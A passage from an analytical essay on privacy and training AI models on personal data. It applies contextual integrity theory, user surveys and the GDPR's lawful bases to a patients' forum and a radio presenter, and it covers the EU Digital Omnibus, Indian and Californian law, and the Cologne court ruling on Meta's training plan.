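The five parameters do not capture this difference, because in both versions the same developer copies the same recordings on the same condition. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded by the computer scientist Anupam Datta, who had urged her to add a sixth parameter for use. Training is a strong reason to add it, because one dataset can be used to train many models. Kumar and colleagues consider purpose in step 2, when they identify the context, so it is part of the analysis but easier to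 overlook than a separate parameter would be.

#### Imitation

The theory explains only part of what is wrong with imitating the presenter. The voice is information about a person, and the user has moved it from a setting where listeners knew who was speaking to one where they may not. But somebody made up the new sentences, so they are not information about the presenter. If the copy endorses a politician, the main wrong is closer to forgery than to a leak, because the copy attributes to the presenter an opinion they never expressed.

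It fits the poster better. Suppose the poster's employer asks a model about staff with chronic illnesses, and the answer repeats details from the forum. Information that a patient gave to other patients has then reached the employer, which is about as clear a breach as is possible under the theory.

### What people expect

Researchers can investigate whether a norm exists, because that is a factual question about what people in a setting accept. They had an opportunity in June 2024, when Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, announced that it would train generative models on its users' posts, photos and captions. Gómez Ortega, Morales Ornelas and Genç (*Surrendering to Powerlesness*, 2025) interviewed 20 Latin American Instagram users aged 21 to 61, ten living in the EU and ten in Latin America.

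The researchers built their questions around Nissenbaum's parameters. The recipient was always Meta, the subject the participant, and the transmission principle Meta's policy. They varied the sender, who was either the participant or someone who had tagged the participant, and the type of post, such as a selfie, a picture with friends or a photo of an activity. Each participant judged up to ten of these information flows while looking at examples from their own accounts.

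Participants' answers depended heavily on the type of post. They generally accepted the use of landscapes, food, pets, generic comments, faces hidden by a heavy filter and posts made for professional purposes, but not recognisable faces or intimate details. Several also objected to uncredited use of pictures they had put work into. Posts that showed other people were always unacceptable, especially if those people were children, had died or did not use social media. One woman said her own permission would not be enough for a photo with her mother and grandparents, because nobody had asked them.

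Participants with public accounts were more relaxed about strangers seeing their posts, but not necessarily about Meta training on them. Nissenbaum's theory predicts this, and it counts against the view that people stop caring where something goes once they publish it. The age of a post also mattered. One participant was uncomfortable that Instagram would "just come back" to a post from years ago and start using it.

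Sixteen of the 20 interviewees had not known about Meta's data processing or the new policy, and 18 had not known that they could object to it. Fourteen opted out, 13 of them during the interview. Many of the 14 would still have let Meta use their landscape pictures, and some of the six who stayed in would have held back their family pictures, so a single yes-or-no choice suited neither group well. Of those six, some wanted to contribute to better models, some preferred to wait and see, and others did not trust Meta to honour an objection.

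These figures are weak evidence about users in general. The sample is small, and to support what they call data activism, the researchers explained the policy, led participants to the form and helped them fill it in. The 14 objections show what people may do after an hour's conversation with somebody who knows the subject. The reasons people gave are more informative than the count. Participants on the two continents held similar views, although seven of the ten in the EU knew of the GDPR and none of those in Latin America knew their local law. This suggests their expectations did not come only from the law.

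*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) draws on interviews to describe "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their material from training if they had enough information and a real chance to refuse. One interviewee had realised that all her public writing, including her research blogs, was now training data. Another insisted that continuing her work on a platform should not count as consent. Some of this evidence is second-hand because the interviewees also described what they thought other contributors would want.

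The privacy campaign group noyb (2025), which is chaired by Max Schrems and is on one side of a legal dispute, commissioned the Gallup Institute to conduct a larger survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7 per cent wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training (10 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women). Twenty-seven per cent had never heard of the plan. Forty per cent of Instagram users remembered seeing the notification in the app, and 39 per cent of Facebook users remembered the email.

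noyb had already sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action when it published these results. It needed evidence about users' reasonable expectations, which bear on whether Meta may rely on legitimate interests instead of consent. noyb's stake in the results is a reason to look closely at the question, but not to dismiss the answers. Only a very slanted question could hide widespread enthusiasm, so the 7 per cent figure is good evidence that enthusiasm was not widespread.

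The survey is weaker evidence of a norm against training. People can accept that a neighbour may play music until ten o'clock without wanting the music, and similarly, someone who does not mind training may not count as wanting it. "Expecting" training also has two meanings. The 73 per cent who had heard of the plan could expect training in the sense of predicting it, but contextual integrity concerns what people are entitled to expect, and news coverage of a company's plans does not change that.

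### From attitudes to norms

An attitude is what somebody wants or dislikes, while a norm is a rule that people in a setting take to apply to everyone there, including themselves. Researchers can easily measure attitudes in a survey and report them as norms.

According to Kumar and colleagues, people agree with each other more when asked about particular flows of information than when asked about general ideas such as privacy or control. Nissenbaum reports that in two large studies she conducted with the business ethicist Kirsten Martin, people interpreted a description in different ways if it left out any of the five parameters.

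*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners whether companies should be able to train on publicly available data, such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, without explicit informed consent. This wording is a problem because a respondent who pictures a government report is answering a different question from one who pictures a cousin's holiday photos. Gómez Ortega's participants would probably have answered the two differently. Asking practitioners as well as the public was a good idea, because the people who build models may have their own norms about what they can take.

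Researchers usually avoid such ambiguity by using factorial vignettes. They write a one- or two-sentence scenario with several blanks, fill the blanks at random from a list of options, and have each participant rate many versions. Because the options vary independently, a statistical model can estimate how much each one changes the ratings. Kumar and colleagues quote one vignette in which Instagram acquires a year of a person's physical activity data and uses it to infer their political views.

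In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 300 participants each judged 30 vignettes about the reuse of chatbot conversations, rating how appropriate each scenario was and how much it concerned them. The appropriateness rating is closer to a norm, because people may worry about a flow of information they consider legitimate, such as a tax inspection, or think a flow improper but feel no personal concern.

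*Exploring Users' Contextual Privacy Perspectives to Support GenAI Governance*, presented by Frik, Alhaidary and colleagues at a workshop in April 2025, proposes a similar study. Americans who use generative AI every week would imagine a fictional tool called ProdigyHub. The researchers would vary its purpose, whether people used it at work or at home, and whether it handled text, audio, images or video. Participants would rate how appropriate it was for the tool to share their data with recipients such as the US government, foreign companies and human moderators.

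Both designs focus on what people type or upload to an AI tool. Someone who posted on a forum in 2014 was not using an AI tool and had no reason to think about one. Frik and colleagues planned to ask about scraping public data only in a follow-up questionnaire, outside the vignettes. To cover the forum poster's situation, a study would also have to vary the original setting, for example by having participants compare a patients' forum with a news site's comment section or a professional blog.

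### When there is no settled norm

Frik and colleagues also warn that people's views of generative AI may still rest on their understanding of older technologies. Gómez Ortega's participants seemed to have no clear picture of training. They could roughly explain why they saw an advertisement for running shoes, but could not say what a model would do with a swimsuit photo. If people do not understand a practice, they probably do not already share norms about it, and a critic may conclude that there are no norms for training to breach.

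In the heuristic this would be a lacuna, meaning that no entrenched norm covers the practice, and the analyst would still evaluate it. The burden of proof would change, however. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of entrenched norms because she thinks they usually reflect a compromise between many interests. A developer who breaches one has to show that the new practice is better. If there is no norm, neither side has a presumption in its favour. Nissenbaum came to accept that many digital practices have no obvious precursor, and that an analyst can then assess the flow without comparing it to an older one.

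The forum still had a relevant norm, even though training was new. Patients understood whom they were writing for and what they would get in return, and that understanding could exclude some outsiders without naming every one. The argument that no norm applied is more convincing for material that belongs to no community, such as an anonymous description of a kettle on a shopping site.

Critics of the presumption in favour of existing norms argue that norms often suit whoever had the power to establish them, so deferring to norms may protect an unfair arrangement. Nissenbaum concedes that critical theorists may find her view of settled norms naive. She answers that the later steps of the heuristic apply to old norms as well as new practices, and can expose a bad convention.

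The opposite worry is more pressing for training. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, argues that people can get used to being observed, so laws that take their thresholds from social norms protect them less and less. As with Solove's reasonable expectations, training could become the norm just by being common, and the presumption would then favour the developers. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell resignation from approval. Some of Gómez Ortega's participants already sounded resigned. They disliked what Meta was doing but could not imagine leaving Instagram, and one spoke of having to accept it.

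Defenders of the theory can answer that even a common practice is legitimate only if it passes the evaluation of interests, values and purposes. That is true, but the verdict then depends mostly on that evaluation, and people disagree far more about values than about who sent what to whom.

Critics therefore complain that the theory can support almost any conclusion. *Trojan Horse*, an article on what would happen if judges adopted contextual integrity as a legal rule, collects several versions of this complaint. A scholar named Rule argues that the theory is too ambiguous to give definite results, and the law professor Neil Richards calls it a manipulable "theory of creepy". Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte add that it would further marginalise vulnerable people.

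The forum shows how the manipulation could work. A developer will say that the relevant context is the open web, where norms are loose, while the poster will say that it is healthcare, where they are strict. The roles and purposes involved offer a rational basis for arguing about this. Members joined the forum as patients to discuss an illness, which is good evidence for the poster's description. Instagram is much harder to classify because people use the same account for friends, work and business. In settings like that, the heuristic is useful mainly as a list of questions a decision-maker might otherwise forget, and it cannot be relied on to lead two judges to the same answer.

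### How the verdict can differ from a verdict on consent

Like Solove, Nissenbaum (2011) argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that people cannot know enough to make a real choice when they agree to a privacy policy, however clear it is. She proposed that the norms of each context should limit what websites may collect and share, regardless of what users have agreed to.

A use can therefore have consent and still fail her test. Suppose the poster returns to the forum and knowingly agrees to let a developer train on all forty messages. Some of the messages quote other patients or describe what those patients went through, and the poster cannot give permission on their behalf. Similarly, if the radio presenter agrees to training, that agreement does not cover the listeners who phoned in.

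A use can also fit the setting without consent. Suppose the forum's volunteer moderators, without members' agreement, train a small model on old messages to detect spam and to alert moderators when a member seems to be in crisis. The messages stay with the people who run the forum, and the model helps the members the forum exists to support. This flow of information is appropriate on most reasonable views of the setting, though a good moderator would still tell members about it.

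The two tests can disagree because they are used to judge different things. Consent determines whether a particular person can complain of being wronged. Contextual integrity is used to judge a practice by its effect on everyone in the setting. Suppose the presenter, with full understanding and for a small fee, lets the station clone the voice and use it for the overnight news. The station has not wronged the presenter, but the presenter's consent does not resolve the effects on other people. Other presenters will find it harder to negotiate once one of them has accepted so little, and listeners may believe that a person is awake in the studio to correct a mistake.

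## Finding a lawful basis for training on data taken from the public web

Training that fits the setting the data came from may still be illegal under data protection law, which can also allow training without anyone's consent. Under the GDPR, every controller needs a legal basis for "processing" personal data, which includes collecting, storing and using it. A developer therefore needs one before copying the forum poster's messages into a dataset, well before training starts. The six legal bases are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, protecting somebody's vital interests, carrying out a public task, and legitimate interests.

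### Why developers who scrape rarely rely on consent

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It is freely given only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. It is specific if it covers a stated purpose, and informed if the person knows at least who the controller is and what the data are for. It is unambiguous if the person makes a statement or takes another clear action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The controller must be able to prove consent and must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it.

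Someone who pressed "post" in 2014 took a clear action, but they did not consent to the developer's training because they did not know the developer existed or agree to any of its purposes. A presenter's contract with a station also does not give an outside developer a lawful basis.

Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. After a consultation that began in January 2024, its regulator, the ICO, considered all six lawful bases in *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models* and found five unlikely to apply.

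| Legal basis | Why the ICO thinks it is unlikely to apply to scraping |
|---|---|
| Consent | The developer has no direct relationship with the people concerned, they could not have anticipated the use, and they probably could not revoke consent without costly retraining |
| Contract | These people have no contract with the developer |
| Legal obligation | No law obliges developers to scrape |
| Vital interests | Training a generative model does not protect anybody's life |
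| Public task | Commercial developers have no official role that includes it, and public bodies very probably have none either |

The remaining lawful basis is legitimate interests. In the ICO's survey, 19 of the 31 respondents agreed with its initial analysis. Respondents from the creative industries often preferred consent. The ICO replied that an imbalance of power between a creator and a company can make it hard for the creator to consent freely, and that consent to training cannot practically be withdrawn. It added that consent under data protection law is separate from the permission that copyright law may require.

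The GDPR gives its six legal bases equal standing, so a developer does not have to try to obtain consent before relying on another basis. A bank, for example, can screen payments for fraud without asking the payers for consent. But the difficulty of obtaining consent is not itself a legal basis. If a developer cannot rely on legitimate interests either, it may not use the data.

Consent is still practical for small datasets that a developer puts together deliberately. A company that records thirty voice actors for a speech model knows all of them, can explain what the model is for, and can store each actor's recordings separately in case one of them withdraws.

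### The three tests, applied to the forum

According to the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping, adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, a controller that relies on legitimate interests has to pass three tests. It must be pursuing a legitimate interest, the personal data must be necessary for that interest, and the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned must not take precedence. A company that relied on this basis to scrape a patients' forum and build an assistant that answers questions about living with a chronic illness would have to pass all three.

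The purpose test is the easiest to pass. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors. The Board's Opinion 28/2024 requires the interest to be lawful, precisely stated and real, and gives a conversational agent that assists users as an example. The ICO would accept a trivial interest, though such an interest is less likely to prevail in the later balancing test. It warns developers not to assume that a model benefits society because it is innovative, as several respondents had argued. The company would do better to produce evidence of benefit, such as tests of whether patients find the assistant's answers useful.

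The necessity test is harder. It makes more sense to apply it by comparing ways of obtaining the data than by considering one person's contribution. The model would almost certainly be just as good without the poster's forty messages, but the same is true of nearly everyone else in the dataset, and a developer who left all of them out would have almost nothing to train on. The ICO first thought that most generative AI training probably needed scraping. Respondents then described publishers who collect personal data directly from people and license it openly. The ICO now regards necessity as unsettled and expects developers to explain why they cannot use another source.

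The company in this example could approach the forum's operator, but it would still need its own legal basis because the operator cannot consent for the members. The EDPB suggests precise collection criteria, filters that exclude certain categories of data, and synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones). Because these methods are available, the company would struggle to show that it needs the details that identify this patient.

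In the balancing test, the company can count its own profits and any help the assistant gives to other patients. It must weigh these against the poster's loss of control over an account of their illness and the risk that the model will repeat recognisable details to an employer or an insurer. The ICO considers scraping for generative AI high-risk because the technology is new and the processing is "invisible", meaning that people do not know anyone is using their data.

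Controllers who obtain personal data indirectly must normally inform the person it concerns. The EDPB accepts that a scraper may not have to inform people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer that has only a forum username will often be in that position, and will publish a general notice on its own website instead. Somebody who stopped visiting the forum years ago is very unlikely to find that notice. The ICO reports that many developers do not meet even their basic duties to inform people, and thinks they will struggle to pass the balancing test if people cannot exercise their rights as a result.

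### What the poster could reasonably expect

People's reasonable expectations also count in the balancing test. Opinion 28/2024 lists several factors: whether the data were public, the relationship between the person and the controller, the nature of the service, the context and source of the data, the possible later uses of the model, and whether people know that their data are online. The messages were public, which favours the company, but most of the other factors favour the poster, who has no relationship with the company, was writing for other patients and may have forgotten that the messages exist.

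It is less clear which date matters. Recital 47 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory text before its articles, refers to what people can expect at the time and in the context of collection. The poster wrote in 2014, when hardly anybody foresaw that companies would train chatbots on forum posts. The company collects the messages in 2026, when many people know that developers scrape the web. If the later date counts, developers can help make scraping lawful by doing a lot of it, a weakness that Solove's standard of reasonable expectations shares.

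The reference to context limits this argument. A person can know that developers scrape the web in general without expecting them to take messages from a patients' forum. The poster had also left the forum before this knowledge could have influenced what they wrote. The Opinion adds that a controller cannot infer that people expect the processing merely because it published the information the law requires.

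### Measures that can change the result

A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing test may pass it by reducing the risks. The EDPB suggests excluding certain sources by default, collecting only freely accessible data, making it easier for people to exercise their rights, and deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible. Developers can also limit memorisation during training. Opinion 28/2024 mentions giving people an unconditional right to opt out, and waiting a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it so that they have time to opt out. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra protection.

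It is uncertain how well these measures work in practice, because respondents suggested many technical safeguards to the ICO but gave it too little verifiable evidence to assess them. Some developers of "open-access" models, which other companies can build on, argued that their licences and terms of use protect people from misuse. The ICO accepts such terms as a safeguard only if they include data protection requirements and the developer makes sure that users of the model meet them.

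The company would have a respectable case under the balancing test if it warned members and removed identifying details, as contextual integrity also suggests, then waited a few months and tested the finished model for memorised passages. Copying and keeping everything would leave it without a respectable case.

For the presenter, the main risk is loss of income. The ICO tells developers to consider financial effects, and gives the example of a fashion model who loses work to an avatar based on their own data. A developer that trains a subtitling system on the radio archive therefore faces much less risk under this guidance than one that sells synthetic presenters. Nissenbaum's five parameters do not capture this difference.

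### Health data and the exception for public data

The forum messages are health data, so a developer needs more than a legal basis to process them. The GDPR treats health data as a special category, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership or sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless one of its exceptions applies. The exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interests, and a developer who scrapes the web is no more likely to obtain explicit consent than ordinary consent.

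Another exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which the Court of Justice interprets narrowly. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court held that social media users make data manifestly public only if they have explicitly chosen, knowing the facts, to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people.

A developer can argue that the poster made the health information public by choosing an open forum. The poster can reply that the messages made public only the illness of somebody with a username. A reader could link that illness to a particular person only by combining the town, the employer and the date of the operation, and it is doubtful whether the poster *manifestly* made that link public. The exception certainly does not cover what the messages reveal about other patients, since those patients published nothing.

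Even if the exception applies, it only lifts the special prohibition, and the developer must still pass the three tests for legitimate interests. The exception also does not cover other data on the same subject. In 2024 the Court held that Max Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow Meta to use data about it from other websites and apps for advertising.

### Sensitive data that a scraper collects by accident

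Under the 2023 case, if a controller collects a mixed dataset in bulk without separating out the sensitive items, even one sensitive item also brings the whole set under the prohibition. Any large crawl of the web will include somebody's diagnosis, religion or vote. Applied strictly, this rule would make it almost impossible to train a general-purpose model lawfully on the open web, however careful the developer was.

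The EDPB looks for a solution in *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling. Four people had asked Google to remove links to pages about, among other things, an alleged affair, a role in the Church of Scientology and a criminal conviction. The Court held that the prohibition on processing special category data applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google cannot check every page before indexing it, so when someone asks it to remove a link, it has to consider whether the prohibition applies.

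In the Board's view, this reasoning can be relevant to the "incidental and residual" collection of sensitive data for training, if the developer takes measures to prevent the data from being collected and disseminated. Developers have to examine each case separately. Collecting a remark about cancer treatment from a cookery blog would be incidental. A forum about Crohn's disease consists largely of health data, and the Board advises developers to exclude websites that structurally contain such data. A company that chose the forum for its patients' stories could not call the collection incidental. The argument is stronger if its crawler merely followed a link there, although a large developer could surely keep a list of health forums to avoid.

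The comparison with a search engine also has a weakness. The Court could let Google wait for a request because Google can then remove the link, but a developer cannot easily remove one person's messages from a trained model. The Board's emphasis on preventing collection and dissemination partly makes up for this.

The ICO was still examining how developers use special category data when it published its analysis. Civil society groups and others had told it that they could not see how developers would ever satisfy Article 9. The ICO made clear that data can be special category data whether or not the controller intended to collect them. Its only exception is for sensitive facts that someone could infer from the data but the controller does not intend to infer.

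### The Council's text of October 2026

The EU is considering whether to add a provision to the GDPR on legitimate interests, the legal basis AI developers usually rely on. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. A discussion note from the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, identifies two changes that concern AI: a new Article 88c on using legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, and an exception for special category data in Article 9.

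The governments opposed Article 88c in a compromise draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Similar wording was back in the text by 21 May, the news service MLex reported. On 21 October the Council agreed its negotiating position and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). In the full text, document ST 14756/2026, the rule on AI has become Article 88bis.

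*Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, summarises the provisions. Companies could process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under the existing Article 6(1)(f), which contains the three tests. Whichever legal basis they used, they would have to take protective measures and respect people's right to object.

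The exception would cover special category data only if their presence in the training data was incidental and residual. A company could not collect them deliberately, so the exception would not help the one that chose the Crohn's forum for its health stories. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, make sure that they did not appear in outputs or reach third parties. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes an earlier draft that also excluded data that companies collect through users' prompts. The exception resembles the Board's use of *GC and Others*, but a statute would give developers more certainty than an analogy with a ruling about search engines.

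KIberblick also highlights a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, from which a controller has removed names and other direct identifiers. Such data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. A developer might buy the forum's messages with each username replaced by a number and argue that the GDPR does not apply. This argument would probably fail for the poster's messages unless the seller had also removed the town, the employer and the date of the operation.

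#### The case for the new article

The law firm Osborne Clarke welcomed the Commission's original proposal. In *Digital Regulation*, the firm expects more legal certainty where companies have found the current rules difficult to apply, and sees no fundamental reversal of policy. Ireland, which held the Council's presidency in October, defends the package on economic grounds. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne as saying the package will reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation.

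The argument for legal certainty has some merit. Many developers already rely on legitimate interests, and both the EDPB and the ICO accept this basis if developers pass the tests for it. A large company can afford to defend a disputed legal basis before regulators and courts for years, but a small one may decide not to train a useful model because it could not afford to lose such a dispute.

#### The case against it

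noyb, Schrems's group, sees the text very differently. In noyb's *AI*, a statement from 23 October 2026, it argues that any processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, because the law would assume that the company's interest prevails. This would also affect people who have never been customers of an AI company, and chats and posts from decades ago. noyb notes that the safeguards the Council has added apply under the GDPR already. It expects the largest American companies to benefit most, since few European ones have as much data or capital. Schrems calls the result a "digital expropriation".

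The main disagreement is over whether the balancing test still applies. According to KIberblick, it does, because the test is part of Article 6(1)(f). That reading fits the reference to the existing provision better than noyb's does, because a legislature that wanted to make all AI training lawful would have no reason to refer developers to a provision whose test they can fail.

noyb's other point is harder to answer. If the balancing test and the safeguards stay as they are, the new article seems to add nothing. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, saw no need for the proposal in a joint opinion of February 2026. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides, they asked for clarity on the assessment and the right to object, and for more transparency, if legislators kept it anyway.

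Courts usually assume that a new provision is meant to have some effect. EDRi, the European digital rights network, warns in *The Digital Omnibus* that this one risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. This seems the most realistic worry. A regulator trying to stop a company from scraping the patients' forum would still apply the three tests, but the company could argue that the legislature had already decided in favour of AI training in general.

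#### Where the legislation stands

The Council's text is a negotiating position and has no legal force. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, although noyb counts Germany as a supporter of the text. The German objections Rudl describes had little to do with training. Germany wanted the Commission to assess the package's effects first, and disliked the Council's plan for how long websites must wait before asking users about cookies again.

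The European Parliament is due to agree its position in February 2027. Parliament, Council and Commission can negotiate a final law only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in early October that Parliament's political camps were still far apart. A 17 November article listed on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still describes the changes to the GDPR as planned. For now, developers have to meet the existing tests without the new article.

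### India and California

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not include legitimate interests as a general basis for processing personal data. A company normally needs consent, which must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous. That consent covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. In one of the Act's illustrations, a telemedicine app asks for permission to use a person's data for its medical services and to read their phone's contact list. Even if the person agrees to both, the consent does not cover the contact list, because the app doesn't need it to provide telemedicine.

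The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. Its example is a woman who publishes her personal data on social media while blogging her views. For other personal data, a company that later wants to use it for a new purpose has to ask for consent again, unless the purpose is on a short list of permitted uses such as medical emergencies. This would appear to make training on such data much harder than in Europe.

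An Indian patient who had written the forty messages would therefore have no protection under the Act against a developer that scraped them. The Act also has no separate category for health data, so the subject of the messages makes no difference. The developer would still need consent to use what one patient had disclosed about another. The presenter's position is less clear, because the exemption extends to data that people have "caused" to be publicly available, and a court might decide that signing a broadcasting contract does this. India published the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave organisations eighteen months to meet the main obligations, so courts have had little chance to settle such questions.

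The California Consumer Privacy Act does not require a legal basis for collecting personal information. It gives residents rights against larger businesses, including the rights to see their information, have it deleted and stop its sale. These rights do not apply to "publicly available" information, which the Act excludes from its definition of personal information. The exclusion covers anything that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public.

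California's exclusion is wider than India's because it also covers information from widely distributed media and information that a person told somebody else without restricting it to a specific audience. If the poster had told a friend about the operation and the friend had written about it online, a developer could probably treat that as public too. Under the GDPR, the friend could not make the information "manifestly public" by publishing it, because the poster did not publish it.

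The presenter's broadcasts would probably count as widely distributed media in California. An exception for biometric information might help the presenter, because such information is not "publicly available" if a business collects it without the person's knowledge. The Act's definition of biometric information includes voice recordings from which someone could extract a voiceprint, but it covers only information used, or intended to be used, to establish a person's identity. A developer training a speech model can reply that it wants the presenter's recordings to generate speech, not to identify anyone.

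## Reusing the data of a service's own users

A forum operator, social network or chatbot provider already holds its users' data and has told them, in its terms and privacy policy, what it will do with the data. It can also contact most of them by email or in an app, so it can ask before using the data in a new way. A developer that scrapes the web usually cannot reach the people whose data it collects.

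Suppose the company that runs the patients' forum wants to train a language model. It already has the forum poster's forty messages, and probably still has the email address the poster registered with. But it collected the messages to show them to other patients, and under the GDPR that purpose limits what it may do with them later.

### Whether the new purpose is compatible

Purpose limitation bars a controller from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. If the person has not consented to the new purpose and no law provides for it, the controller must consider the five factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR. The table applies these factors to two models that the forum's operator might train.

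| Factor | A search tool that finds old threads for members | A language model that the operator licenses to other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close, since both help patients read each other's messages | Weak, since the buyers may have nothing to do with the forum |
| Context of collection, including the relationship with the person | Members expect the operator to run and improve the forum | Members did not join to supply a product |
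| Nature of the data | Health data | Health data |
| Possible consequences for the person | Few, because the messages stay on the forum | The model might repeat recognisable details to an employer |
| Safeguards | Members can still delete their messages | The operator would have to remove identifying details and test the outputs |

The search tool is probably compatible with the original purpose, and the licensed model probably is not. The factors have no fixed weights, and the operator makes the assessment itself unless a regulator or court reviews it. The main difference from consent is that the poster plays no part in this assessment. If the poster agrees to the new purpose, the operator does not need to compare the two purposes.

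Lawyers disagree about whether a compatible use needs its own legal basis. Recital 50 of the GDPR suggests that the basis for the original collection is enough. But the Higher Regional Court of Cologne held in a 2025 case about Meta that Article 6(4) does not by itself permit processing. On that view, the operator must also pass the three tests for legitimate interests. Either way, the operator needs an exception to the ban on processing health data.

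### The right to object

Article 21 lets people object, on grounds relating to their particular situation, to processing that a controller bases on legitimate interests or a public task. The controller must then stop unless it needs the data for a legal claim or can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. The right to object is unconditional only for direct marketing, where people don't have to give reasons and the controller must always stop.

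A person who posted forty messages on a forum could object to training on them because a former colleague might recognise who wrote them. The operator would struggle to show a compelling need for so few messages out of a whole forum. The small size of the contribution therefore helps the person's objection, although it also makes it hard to argue that training harms them.

A right to object is still much weaker than a requirement of consent, because it is an opt-out that lets the operator use the messages if the poster does not reply. People can also refuse consent without giving a reason. To offset some of this weakness, the GDPR requires controllers to tell people about the right to object clearly and separately from other information, but that only helps those who read the notice.

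### Meta's plan to train on public posts

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on public content that adults in Europe had shared on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC is Meta's lead EU regulator because Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland. In June, Meta emailed users about a new privacy policy that would take effect on the 26th. Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis for the training and offered users a form for objecting.

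*AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) reports that the form was so hard to find that content creators and news outlets published step-by-step guides to it. noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing among other things that the policy would also let Meta use non-public data. Meta replied that it would train only on public content, and not on content from under-age users. The DPC also had concerns, and Meta paused the plan that month.

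The DPC then asked the EDPB for an opinion, which became Opinion 28/2024. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced a revised plan to begin training on 27 May, using adults' public posts and comments and their interactions with its AI features. Users had about six weeks to object or to make their posts private.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *DPC statement on Meta AI* (21 May 2025) lists the changes Meta made at the regulator's request. Meta made the objection form easier to use and made it work inside the apps, gave users longer notice, and told them how to switch all their published posts to private. It also updated its filters, its de-identification of the data and its written assessments, including one on compatibility. The DPC did not forbid the training, but required Meta to report by October on how well the safeguards worked.

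The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the regulator's "engagement" with companies as voluntary, distinct from an inquiry, and aimed at influencing products before launch. LinkedIn went through this process before it planned to start training on its members' data in November 2025, according to the commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). X, by contrast, faces a formal inquiry into its use of European users' data to train generative models, according to the commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

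By engaging with a company, a regulator can improve an objection form before anyone needs it, whereas an inquiry may end years after the training. But the regulator and the company discuss the terms without the users, who usually get no reasoned decision they could challenge.

### The Cologne ruling

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, applied on 12 May 2025 for an injunction to stop the training before it began. The Cologne court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day. In urgent proceedings like these, a court reviews the law only summarily and accepts a fact if it is more likely true than not.

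The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant that suits regional habits. On necessity, the consumer organisation proposed using anonymised or synthetic data instead, and argued that Meta had to justify every item. The judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative in the time available, and thought an impossible test would make legitimate interests useless as a legal basis for training.

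In the balancing test, the judges gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public and that search engines could find them. They also found it easy enough for users to object or make their posts private, and thought Meta's safeguards would probably reduce the remaining risk. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, those safeguards covered names, email addresses and card numbers but did not hide faces in photos.

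The judges were stricter about what users could reasonably expect, holding that they could expect AI training only on what they had posted since 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. They also held that the industry's practice of scraping the web does not shape legitimate expectations. This reasoning would help the forum poster, who wrote in 2014. But the court dismissed the whole application, including the part about older posts, so the lack of any expectation was not enough to decide the balancing test in users' favour.

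#### Sensitive data and other people's data

The court held that users who post about their own health in a public account have manifestly made that information public. It thought that the prohibition in Article 9 applies to sensitive information about someone else only once that person asks Meta to remove it. heise online reports that the judges were unsure of this and said they would refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

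A right to object may not protect people who appear in other users' posts. If someone mentions a cousin's cancer in a public post, the cousin may never learn of the post and so will not ask for its removal. The court acknowledged that an objection protects third parties only if the account holder makes it, and that nobody can object for the accounts of schools, kindergartens or companies.

#### Criticism and support

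The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the dismissal convincing. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable".

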